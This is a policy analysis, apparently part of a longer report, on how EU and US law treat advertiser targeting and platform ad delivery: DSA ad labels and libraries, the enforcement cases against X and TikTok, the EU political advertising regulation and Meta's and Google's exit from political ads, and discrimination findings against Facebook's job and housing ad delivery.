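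In 2025, Zard and colleagues reported that ad labels on YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram almost never showed users whether a targeting parameter came from the advertiser or from the platform's own inferences and optimisation. The labels seldom mentioned data from other websites. YouTube sometimes gave only a general explanation, such as "Because of your interests".

Some labels also left out targeting that had evidently taken place. In an experiment on YouTube, the researchers used profiles that had opted out of personalisation. The labels on the ads these profiles saw mentioned only age and general location, but the researchers found that the profiles' search terms had triggered the ads.

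Zard and colleagues propose a label with three parts. For a man who sees the job ad, it might contain:

- **Advertiser-declared parameters:** adults living in the city.
- **Platform-inferred signals:** an interest in construction work, which the platform inferred from the pages he follows.
- **Algorithmic delivery factors:** a prediction that he is likely to apply.

The label would also give each parameter's source and actual value, such as "location: Amsterdam" instead of just "location". This would be a clear improvement, but the employer and the platform share responsibility for the delivery factors, because the employer asked for applications and the platform predicted who would apply. The label should therefore also name the goal of getting applications and attribute it to the employer.

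### Ads on other websites

A smaller platform that sells ad slots through open auctions often lacks the information for such a label. The advertiser's targeting criteria are held by a "demand-side platform", a service that bids on the advertiser's behalf and has to send them to the smaller platform.

In 2024 IAB Tech Lab, the ad industry's standards body, added a way to do this to OpenRTB, the technical standard for these auctions. Zard and colleagues found that it has only three user parameters. "Profiling" means that the bidder relied on the user's consent to profile-based ads. "Basic advertising" covers data such as device type, IP address and the page the user is visiting. "Precise geo-location" means a location accurate to within 500 metres, but does not include the location itself or show whether it is current.

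A woman reading about depression might therefore see a clinic's ad labeled "basic advertising", although the page suggests she may be interested in treatment. If the label reads "profiling", she does not learn what the profile contains. She can withdraw her consent to profiling, but cannot see or correct the interests that the bidder used.

The European Digital Advertising Alliance, which issues the industry's guidance on consumer-facing labels, calls the three parameters a baseline and allows platforms to add others. Zard and colleagues expect many platforms to show only the baseline, because the technical standard makes it hard to include others. None of the three distinguishes the advertiser's choice from the bidder's predictions.

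The DSA also provides for voluntary codes of conduct on online advertising, which could cover firms outside the Act, such as some ad exchanges. Jaursch (2024), in *What DSA codes of conduct for online advertising can achieve*, warned that firms have little incentive to follow such codes because regulators cannot directly punish breaches. He also doubted that more information would always help, since people may feel overwhelmed or be unable to act on it.

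### What the libraries record

Zard and colleagues also compared the ad libraries of Meta, Google and X. Meta's library is easy to search, but it shows only targeting by age, gender and location, not by interests or lookalike audiences. Meta keeps a separate, more detailed dataset for ads it classes as political. Users cannot search Google's library by keyword, and it gives broad categories such as "demographics" without the values the advertiser chose. X lists terms such as "computer games" without explaining whether they are interests, keywords or something else. Entries in Meta's and X's libraries do not show whether the platform's algorithms helped choose the audience.

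Google's library also gave wrong information about who chose the audience. The researchers ran a test campaign without selecting contextual signals (the content around the ad), but the library recorded those signals as the advertiser's choice. Such an error could lead a regulator or civil society group to accuse an advertiser of something that Google's system did. These errors matter more because complaints such as the one against X in July 2025 rely on library entries.

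The researchers found a different mismatch among ads shown to YouTube users in Germany. Many labels cited the user's interests, but the corresponding library entries did not. Zard and colleagues treat this as an inaccuracy in the library, and it may well be, but both records could also be correct. If the advertiser selected no interests and Google's system used them to choose viewers, Article 26 would require the label to mention them, while a narrow reading of Article 39 would allow the library to omit them. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without seeing how the advertiser set up the campaign.

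They would also need to match a label to its library entry, which is difficult on Google because it doesn't give the two a common identifier. Zard and colleagues recommend adding one and having the library show whether each parameter came from the advertiser or the platform.

### The cases against X and TikTok

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The three breaches concerned X's ad library, the blue checkmarks on paying users' accounts and barriers to researchers. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that the library was not searchable, reliable or available through an application programming interface (API), which lets software retrieve entries in bulk.

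*What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the evidence about X's ad library. Users had to choose one member state, one advertiser and a period. They could not search by the ad's content, the payer or the targeting criteria, so someone looking for job ads that excluded women would have needed to know which employers to check. X also made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one, so checking one advertiser in all 27 member states would have taken 90 minutes.

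In X's library, a French research institute found only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024, and the Commission's own research supported the result. The likely reason was that the library could not retrieve ads from suspended or deleted accounts. If so, the library was least complete for advertisers that X had removed, which may include those that regulators most want to examine.

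X argued, among other things, that the Commission had given it no guidance and had misinterpreted the evidence. The Commission rejected these arguments. Its findings on the library covered access and reliability but not whether entries explained how X's system selected viewers. Anyone can time a search or notice a missing ad, but checking whether an entry omits a delivery factor requires information from inside the company.

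On 16 July 2026 the European Commission announced that it had accepted X's compliance plan. According to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the search tools in its ad library, make the library respond faster, publish more information about ads and provide an API. The announcement does not specify whether the extra information will cover delivery. The Commission accepted the plan, with clarifications, even though the European Board for Digital Services considered the library changes only partially adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

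The Commission's case against TikTok produced more information about delivery. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found TikTok's library in breach, and in December it accepted binding commitments instead of imposing a fine. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reprints the announcement. TikTok must show the full ad with its links, the criteria the advertiser selected, and the gender, age group and member state of the users reached. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok's commitments under DSA published in EU's Official Journal* (2026).

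If the employer in the example advertised on TikTok, the library would therefore show that it had selected all adults and reached only men. The skew would be visible, at least for gender and age, but the entry would not show whether predictions, prices or the mix of people using TikTok that day had caused it. An auditor would still need paired ads or internal data to identify the cause. TikTok made the commitments to end its own case, so they do not establish that Article 39 requires other platforms to publish the same breakdown.

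The October 2026 study published by the European Commission, which criticised the DSA's record on transparency, also found that advertisers and publishers still lacked the information to decide where to spend their money, even when they wanted to behave ethically. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, had brought only piecemeal improvements. The study identifies gaps in EU law that lawmakers could fill to improve transparency and users' control.

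### What researchers can obtain

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms. Under Article 40(12), qualifying researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator can vet researchers and require the platform to give them other data for research on systemic risks. The Irish regulator has this role for Meta, Google, TikTok, X and LinkedIn.

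Researchers could get little from X through the public-data route. According to Fabbri, X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. It rejected some researchers only because they were based outside the EU, although they were studying risks within it. Successful applicants could normally retrieve a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter's earlier academic programme had allowed. X's terms also barred researchers from using automated tools to collect public data themselves. In its 2026 plan, X promised free access, faster decisions and an end to that ban for eligible researchers.

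Even broad access to public data would not explain an ad's audience, because the predictions and bids are not public. Researchers need vetted access to see them, and the Commission's detailed rules for that access took effect only in October 2025. The X decision concerns public data, so it doesn't show what vetted researchers have obtained. In principle, they could request a sample of auctions with the predicted action rates, the competing bids and the sex of the eligible users, which would let them separate the effect of predictions from the effect of prices.

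Vetted researchers' access is also limited because, as Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, a platform can refuse a request for data it does not have, and Article 40 does not oblige it to collect more. A platform that has never recorded its users' religion cannot supply it, even if its models respond to signals of religion.

### Secrecy, gaming and privacy

Trade secrecy is a weak objection to ad labels, because Article 26 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters, not the model or its weights. Facebook has already told advertisers the basic formula for its auctions, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from a label telling one man that he saw a job ad because of his interest in construction pages. Access to models and auction records is more sensitive, so Article 40 lets a platform ask the regulator to amend a request that would seriously endanger confidential information.

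Dishonest advertisers might also use detailed disclosures to manipulate the system. For example, a seller of fake investments could study which pictures reach older people. This risk is real for libraries, where anyone can compare thousands of ads. However, large advertisers can already test pictures and see the age and gender of the people they reach, so a public breakdown would mostly help advertisers with less money for tests. Platforms can disclose who chose the audience while keeping the signals they use to detect fraud out of both labels and libraries.

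Users' privacy is a better reason for caution. A label that reads "interest: kosher recipes" could suggest the user's religion to anyone else looking at the screen. The EDPB noted in its draft guidelines that such information will often be personal data, and warned that intermediaries must not use the disclosure process to learn more about users.

Zard and colleagues fear that companies will use this warning to justify vague labels. They note that the industry's standard list of audience segments has 1,559 entries, and that bidding systems already broadcast such segments to many firms to sell ads. They see no valid reason why firms can send a segment for targeting but not for transparency. The industry's position is inconsistent, although regulators could also conclude that firms should broadcast fewer segments. The warning is even weaker for Facebook or YouTube, because the platform can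 show the information to the user without sending it to anyone else.

### Does a learned model have "main parameters"?

A model may combine thousands of signals, none of which matters much alone. A platform might therefore argue that the model has no main parameters and that any short list of reasons would be made up afterwards.

But a platform could find out which kinds of data mattered by removing each one and checking whether the ad would still win, the same kind of test a regulator might use for sensitive data. Suppose the platform values the job ad at €0.10 for a particular man, because it predicts a 0.5% chance that he will apply, and the best rival ad is worth €0.08. Without his visits to job sites, the prediction falls to 0.35% and the ad is worth €0.07, so he would not have seen it. Without his phone model, the prediction falls only to 0.49% and the ad still wins at €0.098. This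 makes his visits to job sites, but not his phone model, a main parameter.

The platform would have to remove related signals together, because one can stand in for another. It would also have to repeat the test for the retrieval stage. Running the test for every impression could take a lot of computing, but the platform could run it only when a user opens the label, or on a sample of auctions for the library. Meta's newer models produce no separate score for each ad, but the platform can still remove a type of data and check whether the model chooses the same ad.

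## What happened when political advertising rules covered both choices?

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on the transparency and targeting of political advertising restricts both the advertiser's choice of audience and the platform's. It names the two choices separately and sets the same conditions for both. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025, but Meta and Google had stopped selling political ads in the EU by then, so their ad systems have never operated under it.

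### Two definitions

Article 3 defines "targeting techniques" as those that use personal data to address a political ad only to a specific person or group, or to exclude people. It defines "ad-delivery techniques" as "optimisation techniques" that process personal data automatically to increase an ad's "circulation, reach or visibility" and that can lead to only certain people seeing it. Facebook's auction, which predicts who will act on an ad, closely fits the second definition.

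Recital 6 explains why lawmakers included delivery. It describes algorithms that are opaque to the public and whose effect "can differ from what the sponsors" intended. Auditors had measured this skew in party ads since 2019.

Both definitions cover only techniques that use personal data. A local news site that shows the same party banner to every visitor uses neither technique, though it must still label the ad.

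A political ad is a message by or for a political actor, such as a party, candidate or minister, unless it is purely private or commercial. Any message "liable and designed" to influence an election, a vote or a law also counts, whoever pays for it. According to van Drunen, in *What the Political Advertising Regulation Can Do for Researchers (and Vice Versa)*, this would include a fossil fuel group's ad urging people to call their representatives. An ad that mentions climate change to sell sustainable jackets is harder to classify.

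### The conditions and who must meet them

Article 18 allows targeting and delivery techniques for online political ads only if the controller collected the data from the person concerned, which rules out bought lists. The person must also have given explicit, separate consent for political advertising. The article forbids profiling with special-category data even with consent, because recital 77 excludes the exceptions in the GDPR. Controllers also may not use either technique on anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be at least a year below the voting age. Newsletters that a party sends to its own members or subscribers are exempt.

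Article 19 also requires a controller to publish a policy on how it uses the techniques, record the parameters and, every year, assess the risks to fundamental rights. With each ad, the controller must explain the main parameters, the categories of data and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the ad.

The regulation gives some duties to the sponsor (the party or other body behind the ad), some to the publisher that shows it, and some to every firm that provides a political advertising service, such as an agency. But Articles 18 and 19 apply to controllers, and a sponsor, publisher or service provider can each be a controller. According to Recital 52, sponsors and service providers will regularly be joint controllers, because one sets the targeting parameters and the other processes the data when showing the ad. They can be joint controllers even if only one of them has access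 to the data.

The table applies these duties to a party that buys an ad on a social network.

| Duty | Who owes it | For the party's ad |
|---|---|---|
| Declare that the ad is political and supply accurate details of the sponsor and funding (Article 7) | Sponsor | The party |
| Keep records of the service and its price (Article 9) | Every provider of political advertising services | The platform and any agency |
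| Label the ad and attach a notice about its funding and audience (Articles 11 and 12) | Publisher | The platform |
| Meet the conditions on data, consent, profiling and age (Article 18) | Controllers | The platform, and probably the party |
| Publish a policy, keep records, explain the audience and assess risks (Article 19) | Controllers | The platform, and probably the party |

National data protection authorities enforce Articles 18 and 19 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

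### A party ad for a whole city

Suppose the party makes all 400,000 of the platform's adult users in a city eligible to see its ad, bids €0.50 per click and lets the platform find people who will click.

When a party chooses to advertise in one city, the platform has to work out who is there, usually from IP addresses or phone locations. If it uses personal data to do this, even that broad choice is a targeting technique. The platform's search for people likely to click is an ad-delivery technique, so the platform needs consent for both.

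If 60,000 users have consented, only they can receive an ad selected in this way. The regulation is less clear about the other 340,000. Under Article 18(4), people who refuse must get an equivalent version of the service "without receiving political advertising", which suggests they should see no political ads. Recital 81 requires only an alternative without the data processing, so a platform could still show them ads it had chosen without personal data. On the stricter reading, an ad for the whole city could reach at most 15% of the platform's users there.

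Next, the platform predicts who will click. It gives a woman who watches the party leader's speeches a 3% chance, so showing her the ad is worth €0.015. It gives a man who never watches them a 0.5% chance, so showing him the ad is worth €0.0025. If the best rival ad is worth €0.01, she sees the party's ad and he doesn't. Her viewing history can reveal her political opinions, so the platform has broken Article 18 even though she consented and the party didn't target anyone.

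A platform might dispute this under the DSA's ban on ads based on sensitive data, since it never labelled her a supporter. Its case would be weaker under the political advertising rules, because Recital 79 explains that their prohibition includes sensitive traits inferred from ordinary data, whether or not the inference is true and whatever the platform calls the category. The DSA has no recital as explicit.

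Removing the speeches from the model may not be enough. If the model still predicts accurately who will click on a party's ad, it is probably identifying the party's sympathisers through other signals. When predictions are weak, the platform could reasonably argue that a predicted click is not an opinion, because people also click out of curiosity or annoyance. That argument is poor for the accurate predictions that advertisers pay for.

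The platform could comply by showing the ad to consenting users at random, or by predicting clicks from something unrelated to politics, such as how often a person clicks on any ad. The audience might still be mostly men or mostly pensioners. Recital 76 only encourages publishers to minimise discrimination in delivery, and Article 18 restricts the data a system may use but does not limit the skew in who sees the ad.

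### What the DSA alone would not require

Under the DSA alone, the platform could choose the ad's adult viewers from their age, location and ordinary browsing without asking for separate consent to political advertising, provided it had a legal basis under the GDPR. The party would have almost no duties related to the audience. Under the political advertising regulation, the party may share responsibility for a delivery process it cannot see, and even a small party that acts as a controller must publish an annual risk assessment.

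Article 19 would also expand the public record. The DSA requires ad libraries to list the groups an ad was meant for, and Article 19 adds the data used for delivery and meaningful information about the use of AI. Van Drunen expects only modest benefits for researchers, because much of this information is general. Publishers must guarantee the accuracy of only some of it, such as the ad's price and reach. For much of the rest, including whether an ad is political, they can rely on what the sponsor tells them unless it is "manifestly erroneous".

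Van Drunen also warns that the consent rules could favour large parties, which can more easily collect data directly from voters. Small parties that represent ethnic or religious minorities, as several do in the Netherlands, lose an efficient way to reach those voters.

### Why Meta and Google left

Google announced in November 2024 that it would leave political advertising in the EU. Kroeber-Riel (2024) gave the company's three reasons in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*. The definition of political advertising covered too many issues for Google to detect such ads reliably at scale, there was no dependable data on local elections in all 27 member states, and key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. She did not list the limits on targeting or delivery as a reason.

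Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue ads in the EU on 6 October 2025, though politicians could still post without paying. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), the company objected to the EU regulation's "extensive restrictions on ad targeting and delivery" and called the regulation a threat to personalised advertising. It described an "impossible choice" between ending these ads and offering a product that would not work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it.

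Google's complaint about timing was fair. The European Commission adopted the label format in July 2025 and published its guidelines on identifying political ads only in October, the month the rules took full effect, according to its *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Commission launched a pilot of the EU's public repository of political ads a year later, on 12 October 2026.

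### The ads that got through

Most political ads disappeared in Hungary, according to *The Houdini Ads* (2025), a report by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital. The remaining ads came mainly from the government's side, which had more to lose. An analyst told DW that 87% of the country's political ad spending in 2025 was linked to the government.

Before Hungary's April 2026 election, the fact-checking site Lakmusz reported that 14 of the 106 constituency candidates of Fidesz, the governing party, had successfully run political ads on Facebook in January. Meta classed only 19 of the 181 ads by Fidesz candidates that month as political, according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*.

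Meta often caught political ads too late. *The Houdini Ads*, from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes a pro-government group that ran 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos, including a deepfake of the opposition leader Péter Magyar in a straitjacket. Meta eventually labelled 89 of the ads as political, but by then the group had spent at least 56 million forints (roughly €150,000). Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* covers a Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"), which ran 121 political ads for five AI-generated videos. Meta acted against every ad, but in 96% of the observed cases the page published the same content again by the next day.

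As in Hungary, political ads still ran in Cyprus, where voters elected a parliament in May 2026. MEDDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* counted more than 450 ads from five anonymous operations. *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) noted that many other ads came from candidates' official accounts, and that TikTok, which also bans political ads, had sold some of them. In September, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that politicians' ads were also still running in Ireland.

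Meta had already struggled to identify political ads. Bouchaud and Liénard (2024), in *Beyond the Guidelines*, studied 16 EU countries and estimated that Meta moderated only 7.7% of political ads that advertisers had not declared. More than 60% of the ads it did moderate as political fell outside its own guidelines for political ads.

An undeclared political ad can be delivered more effectively than Article 18 would allow if it were declared. Until Meta notices that the ad is political, its system can predict who will respond, as it would for a shoe ad, without asking anyone to consent to political advertising. Viewers do not learn who paid for the ad or why they saw it. Liberties, a European civil rights group, also reported that Google had removed its old repository of political ads. Such records had been useful for studying how parties target ads. According to van Drunen, the Belgian newspaper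 De Tijd, working with researchers, found in 2024 that the far-right party Vlaams Belang had systematically excluded people interested in African countries or Turkish football clubs from its ads.

Under the EU's political advertising regulation (TTPA), a platform that bans political ads is still the publisher of any it sells. The *Joint Civil Society Statement on Meta's Decision to Stop Serving Political Ads* (2025), from eighteen groups, is therefore only partly right that a ban would let platforms "off the TTPA's hook". A platform can rely on a buyer's false declaration that an ad is not political unless the error is obvious, and recital 45 counts an error as obvious if the sponsor's identity reveals it. A platform may therefore be able to rely on a false declaration from an anonymous page about dogs, but it should not be able to rely on one from a candidate's official account.

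### Which parties lost out

*Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that campaigners in three German state elections said they had shifted money and effort to events, regional newspapers and better unpaid posts. One analyst counted 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election, and new parties standing explained only part of the increase. Many campaigners missed being able to target a single constituency, and some had used ads to reach people outside their own "bubble".

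Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) reports that Estonia's conservative Isamaa party now appeals to voters partly through a politician's gardening and cooking videos. The party's secretary-general argued that unpaid reach can work better than ads. That may be true for popular politicians, but in Hungary EDMO found that paid propaganda videos reached millions while comparable unpaid ones got 14,000 to 57,000 views. Liberties (2026) found that influence in Hungary had also moved to proxy pages and paid influencers.

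*The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political ads, argues that the withdrawal helped the German far right. German political advertisers spent about €14 million over the last three months of the 2025 federal campaign. The AfD accounted for only 2.75% of spending on the major platforms, while the Greens spent around ten times as much and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD about five times as much each. The AfD's rivals therefore lost a tool that the AfD hardly used, while feeds continued to reward emotional posts.

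These figures show who stopped buying ads but not how anyone voted, so they cannot support the group's view that the change probably helped shape the result in Saxony-Anhalt. The pattern also does not hold everywhere, because a ban on paid ads hurts the parties that relied on them most, and those differ by country. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found that centrist parties accounted for 70% or more of spending in Germany and Denmark. But in Hungary the biggest spender was the nationalist government. In Estonia the right-wing populist Conservative People's Party spent €75,000 on Meta in the month before the 2023 election, compared with Isamaa's €35,000.

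Charities and campaign groups lost access too, because the rules and Meta's ban also cover social issues. The signatories of the joint statement feared that their fundraising would suffer.

### Why unpaid posts stay outside

When a party posts a video without paying, Facebook's software still predicts who will watch it and shows it to them. It may base that prediction on the same behaviour that would have determined a paid ad's audience. But an online platform that takes no payment for the specific message is not providing a political advertising service as the rules define it. Under Recital 47, the rules on labelling and due diligence do not cover users' posts that a platform spreads for free, unless somebody else paid the user. The rules therefore cover an influencer whom a party pays, but not a supporter who posts the same video unprompted.

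Lawmakers argued about this boundary. As van Drunen explains, a looser payment test would have made it easier to catch hidden advertising, but unpaid political speech has the strongest protection under fundamental rights law. A wider rule would have required platforms to identify political content in all users' posts, and recital 54 says the regulation creates no general duty to monitor such content.

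Articles 18 and 19 apply to controllers using "political advertising", a term that also includes messages a party produces in-house. A lawyer could therefore argue that a video made by party staff is an advertisement even if nobody paid to promote it, and that Facebook's ranking of it is an ad-delivery technique. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would require platforms to get separate consent before recommending any party's official posts, and lawmakers would have stated such a large change explicitly.

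The GDPR still applies to the ranking of unpaid posts, as does the DSA, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The signatories of the joint statement considered Meta's efforts on this unsatisfactory and asked it to disclose how engagement-based ranking affects political content.

### Unworkable rules or a business that needs delivery?

Meta and Google say they left because nobody could be confident of following the rules. Who Targets Me, which supports transparency rules, partly agrees. It thinks lawmakers overreached by also limiting targeting, and that the platforms would probably have stayed under a narrower law. This is plausible for Meta, which complained about the targeting limits, but less so for Google, whose stated objections were to the definition of a political ad. Those objections would also have applied to a law on transparency alone.

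Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) bans political ads "as defined under" the regulation, so after leaving political advertising, the company must still identify the ads it once said were too difficult to identify reliably. It no longer has to do the work of labelling and delivering them lawfully.

The signatories of the joint statement drew the opposite conclusion from Meta's departure. They called "hyper-personalised advertising" the core of its business model and asked it to consider political ads that do not depend on tracking and profiling. The regulation allows such ads if they carry labels and funding details, and does not require Article 18 consent for them. In the commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), Dachwitz likewise accuses Meta and Google of banning political ads out of calculation instead of complying with the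 regulation.

The city example supports part of this view, because a system that sells clicks on party ads can hardly avoid predicting people's political sympathies. Meta objected that the product would not work for advertisers, which is a commercial judgement, not a claim that the law forbids every political ad. German newspapers and cinemas still sell political advertising under the same regulation, so its labelling and funding rules seem workable for publishers that do not personalise ads.

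A simpler explanation, though, is that political ads earned these companies little. Germany's €14 million over three months is tiny beside the $59.4 billion Meta earned from ads worldwide in one quarter of 2026. With so little revenue at stake and potentially large fines, a company might have left even if it could have built a lawful product at modest cost. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how Meta or Google would respond if lawmakers put the same conditions on ads for jobs, housing or shoes, where leaving the market would cost them far more.

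## Who has been held responsible for an audience nobody asked for?

Authorities that have examined skewed ad delivery have mostly blamed the platform. But Meta settled the American case against Facebook without admitting anything, and the Dutch and French equality bodies that found discrimination in Facebook's job ads cannot force Meta to comply. Because the laws in these disputes mention neither targeting nor delivery, claimants have had to argue about whether a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether a platform is only passing on someone else's content, and who decided how to use people's data.

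### Discrimination without intent

Discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. If a warehouse hires only people over 1.80 metres tall and the work doesn't require it, the rule excludes more women than men, even if the employer never considered sex when setting it.

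An indirect discrimination claim depends on what a practice does and whether the defendant needs it, not on intent. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores that had little to do with the jobs and excluded far more Black than white workers. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act also covers this kind of discrimination, known in the US as disparate impact. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, applies the principle to SafeRent, a company that screened rental applicants automatically. Rejected applicants alleged that its use of credit history disproportionately shut out Black and Hispanic people, particularly those with federal housing vouchers. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the system discriminated.

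In the EU, a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as statistics on whom a practice affects. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate, or that the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The job ad in the earlier example reached only men because the system predicted that men were more likely to apply. Showing the ad to whoever is worth most to the employer looks neutral, but it puts women at a disadvantage because they don't hear about the job. The platform would say that its aim was to find applicants cheaply. A claimant could reply that this aim doesn't require an all-male audience, since Meta corrected the audiences of American housing ads at a modest extra cost.

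The platform's defence would be weaker if its model used sex itself as an input, because a claimant could then allege direct discrimination, which EU law seldom lets a defendant justify by cost or statistics. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums where the data supported it. An accurate prediction that men apply more often might fail as a defence for the same reason.

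### The case against Facebook's housing ads

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) accused Facebook of breaking the Fair Housing Act. HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* divided Facebook's process into targeting and delivery. In the targeting phase, Facebook had let advertisers exclude "foreigners", "moms of grade school kids" or people interested in "Hijab Fashion", and draw a red line on a map around areas they wanted to leave out. In the delivery phase, according to HUD, Facebook "alone, not the advertiser" determined who saw an ad, and it considered sex and close proxies for other protected traits, such as the pages people visited and where they went during the day.

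HUD also challenged Facebook's ad pricing, quoting the company's explanation that if there were more and cheaper opportunities to reach men than women, the system would automatically spend more of the budget on men. HUD alleged that an advertiser could not fix the problem by targeting the group the system had passed over, because Facebook might still not show the ad to those people, or might not show it at all. This allegation matters because it is hard to hold an advertiser responsible for an audience it tried and failed to change.

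In HUD's view, a system that grouped users by the pages they liked would inevitably recreate groups defined by protected traits, and would "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users". HUD therefore did not need to show that anyone at Facebook wanted to exclude a group.

Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge. After long negotiations, the Justice Department sued in June 2022 and settled the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the US government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The suit challenged trait-based targeting, lookalike audiences and ad delivery. It alleged disparate treatment by algorithms that relied on protected traits, and disparate impact from algorithms that affected users differently because of those traits.

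The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denied any wrongdoing, and the judge made no finding of liability. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, which is trivial for a company of its size. The more important terms dealt with the two phases separately:

- **Targeting:** Meta could not offer housing advertisers options that described or related to any of the seven traits the Act protects, and it had to withdraw its modified lookalike tool for housing ads. The government had 30 days to object to any new option.
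- **Delivery:** Meta had to build the Variance Reduction System, which corrected only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

Delivery therefore got the weaker protection. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the US non-profit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) criticised the system for leaving out disability, national origin and combinations of traits, such as when an ad reaches Black men and white women but few Black women. She also wanted a fair delivery system to cover insurance, education and health care. The agreement required less of advertisers, who had to certify that they would comply with discrimination law but had no duty to check who saw their ads.

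### After June 2026

The Justice Department announced, when the two sides agreed on targets for the system, that court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The agreement bound Meta only during its term, so it did not require the correction or the independent reviewer's reports after that date.

In May, Corpus and Koenecke still described the system as operating on housing, employment and credit ads, and noted that other advertisers could opt in by labelling their ads as one of these categories. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the 28 June and 1 August versions of Meta's page on the special categories. Meta had added and removed no sentences and had modified two, one of them by deleting the stray words "Play Icon". Meta seems to have kept its published rules for advertisers, but those rules concern targeting, so they are not evidence of whether Meta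 still adjusts bids during delivery.

The reviewer's reports could have answered that question. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports. The latest is from October 2024 and was corrected that December.

The agreement also protected Meta, because the government promised not to sue over the same allegations during the term and gave up its claims up to June 2022. The government could now sue over Meta's later conduct, but it is unlikely to rely on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to stop using that theory as far as the law allows and to review existing court settlements based on it. By November 2025, the docket in Meta's case showed no attempt to end the agreement early. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its own regulation on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts.

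An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so states and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. In February 2025, for example, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta under District of Columbia law over how it delivered for-profit colleges' ads, a practice Imana and colleagues had audited.

The order also does not affect disparate-treatment claims, so the government could still sue Meta if its models used sex to choose who saw a housing ad. But the government would need evidence from inside the company, whereas a disparate-impact case can start from an outside audit. The change in policy therefore weakens the kind of government case that audits support best.

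### Job ads in the Netherlands and France

European claimants relied on audits by the campaign group Global Witness, which posted real job ads on Facebook in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of those who saw ads for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw ads for jobs such as preschool teacher. According to a CNN story carried by KVIA, the tests covered six countries and led to four complaints by Dutch and French groups.

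On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, set out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The Institute treated showing job ads to Facebook users as a service, so Meta, as the provider, had a duty not to discriminate whatever the employer had chosen. The tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. According to MediaLaws, Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender data but did not disprove that this could promote stereotypes.

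The Institute also said that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and take measures to neutralise the effect. A platform that has never measured the skew in its job ads has therefore failed in this duty and has no evidence to rebut the presumption. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Danfoss* (1989), holding that an employer with a completely opaque pay system must prove the system fair once women show that they earn less on average.

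Meta's one promising legal argument is that the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services excludes "the content of media and advertising", which a court could read to cover everything about an ad, including its audience. The better reading is that the exclusion does not cover delivery, which determines who receives an ad but leaves its content unchanged. The Court of Justice has not settled the point, and national law may in any case protect people more than the directive does.

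France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*, the watchdog found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, which amounted to indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and report on the measures within three months. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options.

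In earlier comments, Meta stressed that it didn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. That addresses complaints about targeting but not about delivery. When Meta announced the Variance Reduction System, it wrote that people's interests and activity could affect how ads reach different groups even without such targeting options.

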